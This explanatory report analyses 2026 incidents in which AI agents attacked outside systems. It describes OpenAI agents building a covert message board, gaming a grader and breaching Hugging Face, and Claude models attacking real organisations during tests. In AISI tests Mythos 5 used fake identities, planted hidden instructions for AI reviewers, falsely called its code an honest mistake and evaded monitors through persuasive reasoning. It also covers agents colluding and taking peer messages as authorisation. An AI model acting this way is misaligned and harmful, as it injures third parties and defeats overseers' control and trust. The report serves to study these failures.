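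OpenAI has no evidence that the events of 26 May are connected to the July attack. They still matter for a forecast because agents were using strangers' accounts at an outside organisation more than six weeks before that attack. The protein task is especially relevant because it had nothing to do with security. That incident would not settle the 2027 question about out-of-scope attacks in ordinary use, since the agent was in training rather than in a product, and OpenAI does not say whether the agent gained anything from the token.

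By 26 May, agents had also exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, partly by using information from the notes. A month later, the agents active on the server were taking ExploitGym, the test in which agents turn known flaws into attacks. On 26 June they found a new flaw in Artifactory and made themselves administrators. They controlled the server for about a week, until their traffic overloaded it on 4 July. Security staff discovered the takeover the next day, replaced the server and blocked the routes they knew about. This also erased the messages. The tests resumed on 7 July.

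### The intrusion

The repair held for about two days, until agents got back on the internet early on 8 July. Later that day they found another way to leave messages on the new server. Nextgov's *OpenAI agents rebuilt internal message board in lead-up to Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes how they found ways to address one another, exchange tools and avoid overwriting each other's work.

The fullest account of the next five days is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. They trace the main message board to an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841. The agent had an impossible task, because the flaw it had to use could never reveal the flag, and it posted a request for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were writing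 on the board.

The agents soon worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so any agent could calculate its answer without hacking anything. But some had read the ExploitGym paper and knew that a judge checks how each flag was captured. The agents concluded that a calculated flag would fail, and most of the work on the board was then about making a cheat look legitimate. Some tried to swap their target for an easier one. Others developed ways to falsify the record of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contain small tests of these methods.

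OpenAI's version of ExploitGym had no such judge. An agent could have submitted the flag it had calculated and passed, so nothing that followed was of any use, even for cheating.

On 9 July agents took over a program that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, was running for a related test, and used it as a base outside OpenAI. The next day an agent found 14 exposed Hugging Face logins and posted them on the board. Early on 11 July the same agent found a flaw that made Hugging Face's servers reveal internal files, including passwords, and that afternoon another agent ran its own commands on one of the servers. Less than 13 hours after gaining control of that server, the agents had administrator-level access to several groups of servers. They ran commands on 41 servers and took four private code repositories, along with passwords for Hugging Face's databases and internal chat.

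At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all those coordinating the attack. The investigators think something outside the agents ended their runs, but don't know what. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July, before OpenAI knew that an attack was under way.

OpenAI's agents then returned to the company's systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that by 19 July the agents had administrator control of a research cluster and had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An alert that day finally led OpenAI to investigate. Hugging Face had announced its break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI had contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had stored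 elsewhere. Hugging Face recognised two of the passwords as ones it had replaced after the attack. OpenAI disclosed its responsibility on 21 July.

### How Hugging Face became the target

Nobody at OpenAI named Hugging Face as a target. The agents' instructions were to exploit one program through one specified flaw, with a warning that they would fail if they did it any other way.

Wijk and colleagues trace the search for Hugging Face logins to the agent PHASEONE10841. On 9 July it noticed that the site hosted a restricted collection of another model's attempts at CyberGym, a test that shares many tasks with ExploitGym. It thought the collection might contain something useful and asked on the board whether anyone had a login. About a day later, another agent took up the search and found some logins.

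The agents chose Hugging Face much as a criminal might choose a target: it might have something valuable, and the exposed logins made it easy to find out. But they judged its value poorly. Some agents thought Hugging Face might host the scorer or the programs they had to attack, and the investigators could not work out why. One of the main coordinators assigned agents to look for such a connection, although it considered one unlikely, and seems to have lost interest when they found nothing. The agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers had no clear plan either. It reasoned that old logs might contain new ideas and that it had budget to spare.

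A forecaster could have guessed that agents stuck on a test would look for material about it. Predicting the victim would have been much harder, because that depended on which site one agent happened to notice and whose passwords another happened to find. Modal's customer became a victim in much the same way, when an agent searching for solutions came across the customer's program.

The intrusion was more clearly out of scope than most such attacks because the instructions set a limit, and the agents' reasoning shows that they understood it. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

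### Why 700 agents joined

About 1,200 agents used the main board between 8 and 13 July, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents read the recorded reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour to find out why they joined. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
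| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtain passwords or systems for general use | 66 |
| Explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned the work | 25 |
| Reset the program under attack | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main reason for about 60% of them, and solutions or records for about 30%. These numbers are rough because the investigators had no time to check the classifications in detail.

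The strangest behavior is in the last row, where agents regularly did work for the board that could not help with their own tasks, and some risked their own success to do it. For example, agents on the board wanted to know what the scorer did after an agent submitted its answer, which no agent could see because submitting ended its run. Coordinators therefore recruited agents to set up a script that would report back, and then to submit. One recruit still had a very large budget, but had already seen its calculated flag and believed that this disqualified it. It hesitated, then concluded "Sacrifice rational" after other agents pressed it to go ahead.

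An agent that has given up on its own task and attacks a company to help other agents comes close to a self-initiated attack. We would still call the attack out-of-scope, because the help served tasks that OpenAI had set, although strictly, they were not the tasks this agent had been given. The investigators do not report how many agents had only this reason, but there were probably few, since 97 of the 100 were also interested in the scorer.

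Many agents noted that the attack was out of scope or possibly unethical, but nearly all of them carried on. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one refused to take part. Another asked the board whether it could email the owner of a restricted dataset from a hijacked account, but dropped the idea when a second agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person). In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found three to six agents that considered alerting a human and none that did.

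Agents could also mistake other agents' messages for permission. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that stopped because its instructions did not cover attacking an outside company. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation.

OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so the share that attacked Hugging Face was a few per cent at most. Among agents that used the board, the share was nearly 60%. Multiplying the number of runs by opportunity, propensity and capability treats the runs as independent, but these were not. Suppose one agent in 10,000 can find its own way onto the internet, so that about two of 20,000 isolated agents get out. If those two can post the method where 1,000 others will read it, the number may be closer to 1,000, an increase that a forecast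 based on tests of single agents would miss.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, which the investigators call the "highly persistent internal model". The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. The investigators do not say how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched, so these shares don't show that Sol is much less likely to attack. One Sol agent reproduced an exploit from the board and ran code on a Hugging Face server, and another copied private data into a public dataset.

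### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI attributes the attack to reward hacking, persistence, unauthorised communication, goals that agents picked up from one another, and missing safeguards.

Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that the people who set the task did not intend. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, which makes actions that lead to a good score more likely. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It exploited a flaw in the test set-up, copied the original and received the reward. In another, an agent had to set the time of a post on a practice social media site that had no option for doing so. The agent took full control of the machine, changed the time directly and was also rewarded. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the internal model and found that this kind of probing became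 more common as training went on. That fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because OpenAI did not train a comparison model without those rewards.

The evidence about persistence is more specific. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents that were allowed to reason more were also more likely to join the board. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be persistent, and had given some agents far larger budgets than its customers can buy.

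OpenAI also trains its models to work with other agents through a dedicated tool, and believes the models carried this habit over to tasks without the tool. In the same review, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

Finally, the agents ran without the cyber classifiers and detailed instructions that OpenAI uses in its products. In preliminary experiments after the attack, a model's tendency to attack outside systems during ExploitGym fell more than 100-fold when it ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. This is the best evidence so far that ordinary use is much safer than these tests, but it comes from one company and one exercise. Products also handle far more runs than a test does, so a rate 100 times lower could still produce attacks.

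### Where the investigators disagree

The accounts differ most clearly on what the agents were after. According to OpenAI's technical report, they "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) had described the attack in July as a plan to steal the answers. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already calculate the answers two days before the intrusion, and were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. In its shorter account, published the same day as the technical report, OpenAI concedes that most of the agents already had the right flag.

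This is partly a matter of emphasis, since 89 of the 100 agents were also interested in solutions or records, but it affects what would prevent another attack. If agents attacked only to get answers, keeping the answers off the internet would remove the motive. An agent concerned about how it will be graded still has a reason to attack after it has the answer, and it could target anyone who might have information about the grading.

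OpenAI also calls the attack an outlier that required a rare combination of events. The investigators could not test this claim because OpenAI's terms excluded the question of whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. Most of these incidents were presumably much smaller than the attack, but they make it harder to regard the underlying behaviour as rare.

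Both accounts attribute the intrusion to impossible tasks. The investigators cite ExploitGym's estimate that 30–40% of its programs cannot be exploited through the specified flaw.

### Limits of the investigation

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and had seven agreed questions to answer. The agreed period began on 26 June, but almost all the material they saw dated from 7 July or later. The events of May and the takeover of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July were out of scope. The investigation also did not cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, both of which a forecaster would want to know.

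They also could not run the internal model, which OpenAI had blocked even its own researchers from using. This ruled out replays like the ones Anthropic ran on its own incidents. METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models involved and study their training data.

The transcripts were far too long for the three investigators to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to read them. It made mistakes, some of which they did not notice for a while, and it tended to describe events from the attacking agents' point of view. They did not catch it lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

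OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report and limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators say they disclosed in the text any redaction that hid something important to their conclusions. They took no payment apart from about $400,000 worth of free model use for the analysis. They also admit that they considered whether a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some drafting decisions.

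The transcripts they could see on their first two visits covered only about 30% of the relevant activity, but the final set covered more than 90% of what happened on the board, so the sequence of events in July is fairly well established. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, still found the limits of the investigation more frightening than the attack.

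OpenAI's own report covers a longer period but leaves out other details. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's report omits the prompt the agents received. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, objects that it includes almost none of the models' reasoning and none of the employees'. The missing reasoning makes it hard to explain why OpenAI did not act sooner.

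### The signals in May and June

In late May, more than six weeks before the intrusion, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and saw agents accessing the internet without permission. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage and decided whether to restart the tests did not know about the board or understand what the communication between agents meant.

On 27 June a security tool detected a scan of OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to agents taking ExploitGym, which were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a way into other systems. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue. OpenAI does not give their reasons. One likely explanation is that they mistook a real break-in for part of the test, since a hacking test is expected to set off security alarms.

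Staff who investigated the outage on 4 July found that agents had taken over the server. They treated this as a fault in the server and replaced it. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. But the internal model had gone through training while the first message board and the route to the internet were open. Replacing the server did not change what the model had learned, and the new board appeared within days.

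Pressure to release models may also have contributed to the intrusion. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that two employees had emailed executives months earlier, worried that nobody was properly monitoring new models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to keep releases on schedule. The newspaper saw the messages, but the claim that no new security measures followed comes from the employees.

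Another signal was the rise in probing and in serious unauthorised communication during training, which OpenAI measured only after the attack. OpenAI had software that monitored agents' reasoning in many of its training runs, but did not use it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI has since tuned the software to catch the kinds of behaviour seen in this attack.

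Outsiders learned of these signals only in August. Their earlier hints were the wiki break-in in Irregular's tests from March and the ExploitGym results from May, which showed agents bypassing the flaws they were given. A careful forecaster could have predicted from these that some agent in a hacking test would soon attack a system outside it, but hardly anything public suggested that hundreds of agents would do so together.

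## Claude models that attacked real systems during misconfigured exercises

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check whether its own models had attacked anyone outside a test. Anthropic found three incidents within days and a fourth in August. Each agent had worked alone, so no message board or pressure from other agents can explain what it did. The agents' internet connection had also been open by mistake, so they hadn't needed to break out.

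### The shared set-up

All four incidents happened during CTF tasks from Irregular, the company that built the MegaCorp tests. Each model got a fictional scenario and a target machine. Anthropic told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access, which Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company noticed until late July.

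Anthropic set no limits on where the models could look for the flag and switched off the cyber classifiers. The three models in the July report still had their normal safety training, which Anthropic leaves out of some test versions. Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work.

News reports such as ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) said the models had escaped, a description that fits OpenAI's agents better.

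### How each model reached its target

In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work, and it tried seven more times during the run. Between these attempts, it found a way onto the internet and came across a machine belonging to an outside organisation. A password stored there gave it administrator access, and it read one person's private information. It stopped only when it ran out of tokens.

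Claude Opus 4.7 was assigned to break into a fictional company whose name was almost the same as a real company's. In four separate runs, it made no progress against the intended target, found the real company's website and attacked that instead. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it downloaded the users' email addresses, read their chat histories and deleted an account. That attack ended when the company's server stopped responding. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but this never led it to stop.

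Claude Mythos 5 read in the exercise's documents that staff at the fictional company regularly installed a Python package that did not exist. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. It spent most of the run getting an account, and at one point looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that routinely scan new packages. One of the companies leaked its login details, which Mythos 5 used to get into that company's live database. The model was preparing another malicious package when its time ran out.

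The fourth model was an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5. Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours. While looking for the target, the model reached the internet, tested whether what it saw was real, and concluded it was in a sealed replica. It scanned about 9,000 possible targets, assumed some were part of other competitors' exercises, and broke into one company's system. Later it recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope, and stopped.

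The Opus 4.7 case is the only one in which the model picked out a particular company, which it mistook for its assigned target. Mythos 5 had no sign that the security company existed until the company's scanner installed the package. The attacks in the July report also needed little skill. According to Anthropic, the models relied on basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords, so better-defended organisations might have kept them out.

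### Two searches of the records

Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic began the search on 23 July and had found all three July incidents by the next day. The two victims that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything. Without OpenAI's disclosure, the incidents might never have been discovered.

The first search, which relied on an AI agent, missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, and found the January incident among them. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first stage flagged 9.2 million, about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else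 as severe.

When a Claude model reviews another Claude model's transcript, the written reasoning in the transcript can mislead it. Anthropic ran one of its regular monitors, also based on a Claude model, on the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. The large search did find the Mythos 5 incident, but it might have missed a smaller break-in with equally persuasive reasoning.

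### Rerunning the models with different evidence

To find out why the models attacked, Anthropic restarted them partway through the transcripts with altered evidence, a method called resampling. For example, researchers added evidence that a website was real just before the model committed to an attack. They continued the transcript many times with and without the change, and another model counted how often the attack went ahead. If attacks are less frequent with the added evidence, that evidence probably affects the model's decision, regardless of the model's stated reasons.

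The rerun model starts from a transcript that already contains a long record of hacking, and it may simply continue the pattern. The difference in rates between two versions of a transcript is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from just before it committed to uploading the package. The model said the internet was or might be real in about 11% of reruns without signs that it was real, and in about 88% with them. But it acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of reruns in both cases. In one rerun, it wrote that the registry looked real or was a very complete simulation, and added "proceeding regardless".

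Mythos 5's behavior changed clearly only when researchers added an unambiguous line saying that the machine was live on the public internet. In those reruns, it never uploaded the package by its original route, but in 22% of them it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead.

Researchers also reminded Mythos 5 to deal only with systems named in its task. It stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns after the reminder. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 and internal model incidents. These transcripts contain between 1,300 and 2,100 actions, so a user who sets limits at the start of a long task probably shouldn't rely on the agent to still follow them at the end.

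Opus 4.7 responded to a different kind of evidence. It already knew the company was real, so further proof of that made almost no difference:

| What researchers added to the transcript | Reruns in which Opus 4.7 acted against the real company |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A registration record showing an established business | 67% |
| A notice on the system that access is not permitted | 23%, nearly all only reading data |
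| A message from the user prohibiting access | 0% |

Opus 4.7 seems to have assumed that it had permission because it could reach the company from the exercise network and the name matched. When researchers asked whether it was authorised, it said yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had authorised it, it always conceded that it had no authorisation. It raised the question unprompted in only 1.5% of reruns.

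Anthropic restarted the internal model from the moment when it had recognised the real company and backed off, to test whether it would stop again. It stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. If every further ten actions brought the same independent chance of stopping, the model would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time (1 − 0.945¹⁰). But a model that has justified continuing once may do so every time, and Anthropic does not know which assumption is closer to the truth.

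Telling the internal model that it could end a broken task without penalty made more difference. It then gave up in every rerun within four turns of losing its target. The early Opus 4.6 had also repeatedly tried to quit. A working exit command might have prevented both incidents and would have taken almost no effort to add.

### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic said the models had mistaken real systems for simulated ones. It mostly blamed the test set-up, calling the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment. It was also somewhat encouraged that its most recent model had stopped by itself.

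On 9 September it withdrew that explanation and named two faults in the models. One is biased reasoning, or interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justify what the model is doing. The other is recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm. The reruns had also weakened the encouraging point about the internal model.

The July explanation, that the models believed they were in a simulation, never fitted most of the seven runs. Opus 4.7 identified the company as real in all four of its runs. The early Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as simulated, though it usually treated the machines as part of the exercise. The explanation could account for the attacks only in the other two runs, those of Mythos 5 and the internal model.

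Anthropic's most striking evidence of bias in the Mythos 5 case comes from a comparison with fresh copies of the model. When shown each piece of evidence by itself, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly identified evidence as real in only 1% of its actions. The comparison exaggerates the bias because researchers had not told the copies that there was no internet, and asked them directly whether each item was real.

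The change in the model's answers during the run is better evidence. Researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it committed to its plan, it acknowledged that they might in up to about 88% of answers. By action 250, the figure had fallen to about 15%, even though the model had seen more of the real internet. It was also about twice as likely to admit possible harm (27% against 13%) when told that the operators would not read its answer.

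Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity with tools that translate it into words. In 19% of the actions where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the translations suggested that it registered them as real. The translations can be false, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

The case for recklessness is stronger because it doesn't require knowing what the model believed. Mythos 5 went ahead about as often when it wrote that the target might be real as when it didn't. Anthropic's second explanation is also somewhat more credible than its first because it is less flattering to the company.

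Anthropic could not find a single cause in training, but it regrets leaving out exercises in which the task was impossible and the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. It had trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few of these exercises and another without them. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but Anthropic chose it because employees found it much more usable. In a later experiment, a version trained on a broader set of such exercises scored 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5.

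Anthropic now thinks it was a mistake to leave the exercises out. The episode is bad news for forecasters because a company's choices can make its next model more likely to attack, and outsiders learn about those choices months later, if at all.

METR is to investigate all four incidents independently. Its agreement with Anthropic runs for an initial eight weeks and allows employees to share confidential information. Until METR publishes its findings, nearly all the evidence comes from Anthropic, although the company has released the Mythos 5 transcript for others to analyse.

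### Simulated versions of the incidents

Four incidents are too few to compare models, so Anthropic built scenarios in which an AI auditor simulates the outside world. The first is a CTF task with no solution within the stated scope. A run counts as severely harmful if the model fakes an identity, plants malicious software, deceives a person or breaks into a third party's system. The second is a set of coding tasks, unrelated to security, that a model can't complete without probing or breaking out of its sandbox. The third is a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face.

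| Model | Severely harmful act in the CTF task | Tried to leave the sandbox | Attacked the simulated Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

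Anthropic presents Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 as improvements. Both improve on Mythos 5, but in the CTF task they did worse than Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, two of the older models that had attacked real organisations. The progress on the sandbox tasks is clearer and probably matters more for everyday use, because those tasks did not involve hacking.

Mythos 5 also stood out on real systems in tests by the UK's AISI, which had deliberately left internet access on, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

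The simulated rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed test, and higher still than in ordinary work, because the auditor actively tries to provoke bad behaviour. The models also had a better excuse than in the real incidents, because in every severely harmful run the model said, correctly, that at least part of the situation was fake. Mythos 5 called the whole environment simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the systems were real but said the people were bots or actors. That excuse offers real victims little protection, because Mythos 5 had said much the same while attacking real systems.

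The Hugging Face scenario provides a comparison that OpenAI's account of reward hacking lacked. Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 in ways that encouraged reward hacking. That version carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the production models ever did. This supports OpenAI's explanation, but only for one model in a simplified simulation with deliberately easy exploits.

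### Unintended actions on ordinary websites

In September Anthropic argued that such behaviour was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack. A month later it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes milder misbehaviour on real websites, some run by US federal, state and local agencies. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, and bypassed restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee. It had also evaded limits on its own tool for fetching web pages.

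Anthropic says the cases had minimal impact and were much less severe than the four incidents. It did not name the organisations and gave few details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Running commands on a stranger's server is still unauthorised access, even if it does little damage. Most of the cases were examples of what Anthropic calls persistence, in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" (report quoted in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026).

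In the best-known case, which involved no break-in, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a made-up tip to the police about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. On 18 July, the model was inventing example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out, and one page about the murder had a tip form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, though the page contained no description. The website marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to investigators. The police learned of it from Anthropic on 7 October, almost 12 weeks later, and called the delay unacceptable.

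Anthropic had prohibited Haiku 4.5 from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive. But Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions did not rule out submitting forms. A rule against contacting the police would have prevented the false tip, but nobody can list every harmful thing an agent might do on a random website.

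These cases weaken the assumption that agents cross boundaries only after someone has told them to hack. None of them would settle the 2027 question about out-of-scope attacks in ordinary use, because that question requires a product open to customers.

Anthropic has responded mainly by giving its models fewer opportunities to attack real systems. After the July incidents it added monitors, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that halt a test or training run when a model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet. In October it switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It can't do the same for its customers, whose agents often need internet access.

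## The UK AI Security Institute incident and its replications

The UK's AISI deliberately connected its test agents to the internet, whereas Anthropic had done so by mistake. AISI also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, because it wanted to know what the agents could do with the resources of a capable human attacker. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, some of the agents attacked real people. AISI spent much of the next three months working out why, and tested whether other models would do the same.

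### An attack on a stranger's software project

The exercise compared an existing cyber range with a new one. AISI ran seven models on the two ranges, 122 runs in all, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run. Most of the 19 were steps in one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

That agent attempted a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software to reach the people who install it. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the agent first tried permitted methods, which failed. It then concluded that its target got software from GitHub, and searched the site for projects that might be connected. It chose one that matched the theme of the exercise. The person who maintained the project had nothing to do with AISI, and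 the agent had not seen any machine in the exercise use the software.

The agent submitted a change containing malicious code. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press for approval. It also planted hidden instructions for any AI coding assistant that might read them. When an outside developer warned that the code was malicious, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and called the problem an "honest mistake". It then tried to add the code again while appearing to have removed it. XenoSpectrum reports that the agent kept going until it ran out of tokens.

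Nobody approved the change. A member of the public opened the code, but in an isolated environment built for suspicious programs. AISI found no real-world harm, but said that in several cases the agents failed only because people were vigilant. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of the conduct as "a severe form of dishonesty".

Anthropic also examined the eight other runs in which Mythos 5 had acted against outsiders. In five of them, the model tried to plant instructions for an AI that it expected to review its code. Elsewhere, it published a fake payment page to spread malware and tried to log in to a real developer's GitHub account.

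Some of AISI's agents also cooperated. One left public messages on GitHub inviting other agents on the same challenge to work with it, and explained how to use the accounts and files it had left behind. Later agents found and used them. OpenAI's agents had needed a shared internal server to cooperate, which OpenAI could replace, whereas AISI's agents used a public website, and AISI had to work with GitHub to remove what they had left there.

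AISI discovered the attack on 28 July, when its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. But the unsanctioned actions had begun three days earlier, and AISI had no software monitoring the agents as they worked. An agent that had not used Tor might have gone unnoticed for longer. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI later scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour.

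### The causes AISI names

AISI's basic explanation is that the agent kept looking for ways to finish a hard task. The agent's standing instructions encouraged this, though much more mildly than those in Irregular's office tests. They included the line "Don't give up if your first approach doesn't work".

The instructions also listed some systems as out of scope, but all of these were inside the exercise. AISI saw no need to forbid attacks on third parties, because it expected the models' alignment training to prevent them. It had accepted the risk of giving earlier models open internet access, and concedes that it did not reconsider this risk quickly enough as models improved.

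Some of the tasks were also faulty. Their instructions mistakenly prohibited attacking a part of the network that the agent had to cross to reach the intended solution, so an agent that read them carefully would see no permitted way to succeed. According to XenoSpectrum, Mythos 5 received such instructions in ten runs and tried to attack the forbidden part in seven of them. (These are not the ten runs with the 19 actions.) An agent might reasonably have suspected an error, but it could have reported it instead of ignoring the limit.

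In some runs the agent attacked outsiders even though its instructions allowed the intended solution, so correcting the faulty tasks would probably make such attacks rarer but not end them.

AISI stresses that the public cannot use these models in the configurations it tested. This is less reassuring for Mythos 5 than for most models because, according to iTnews, Anthropic supplies the model to invited organisations for defensive work, without the classifiers built into its public counterpart, Fable 5.

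### Restarting the attack with an edited summary

During the incident, Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas", as if AISI had invented them for the exercise. If it attacked because of that mistake, correcting the mistake should have stopped it. AISI's follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), tested this.

Long tasks produce more text than a model can take in at once, so the software running the agent periodically condenses the transcript into a summary, and the agent continues from that. Järviniemi and colleagues produced such a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious change. They replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones, then made up to 16 further edits. In some of these, they wrote that the maintainer's account was much older than the exercise, that only a coincidence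 of keywords linked it to the task, and that no machine in the exercise used the software. In others, they stated outright that the maintainer was out of scope and that the attack would affect real people.

The researchers then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while another model, with no internet access, made up the responses to its actions. They ran 25 samples with no edits, 25 with two, and so on up to 16 edits.

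The edits made no difference to how often Mythos 5 continued the attack. Even with all 16 edits in place, it continued in all 25 samples, so a true rate below about 86% is unlikely. The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it, and not every sample ended with an attempt to deliver malicious code.

Next they added a section to the summary headed "DO NOT ATTACK". In it they repeated that the maintainers were real and out of scope, and told the agent to undo what it had already done to them. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could be between about 3% and 31%.

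Facts about the victim therefore had no visible effect, while a direct order stopped most of the attacks. Anthropic had found the same pattern when it reran Opus 4.7, which continued after seeing proof that a company was real but stopped when a user message prohibited access. So a mistaken belief that the targets weren't real is a poor explanation for the attacks.

The test was somewhat harder for the model than it may sound, because the edited summary still listed the attack among the next steps. Mythos 5 had to choose between that plan and the facts against it, and in some samples it noticed the contradiction. The order not to attack was also in the summary. An agent would normally get its limits from the developer or the user, and might take those more seriously. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge this second point but still find the three attacks concerning.

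### What models say and what they do

The researchers also stopped the run at the same point and asked Mythos 5 about the attack. After about four edits, it usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, but when they let it continue from the same summary, it attacked anyway.

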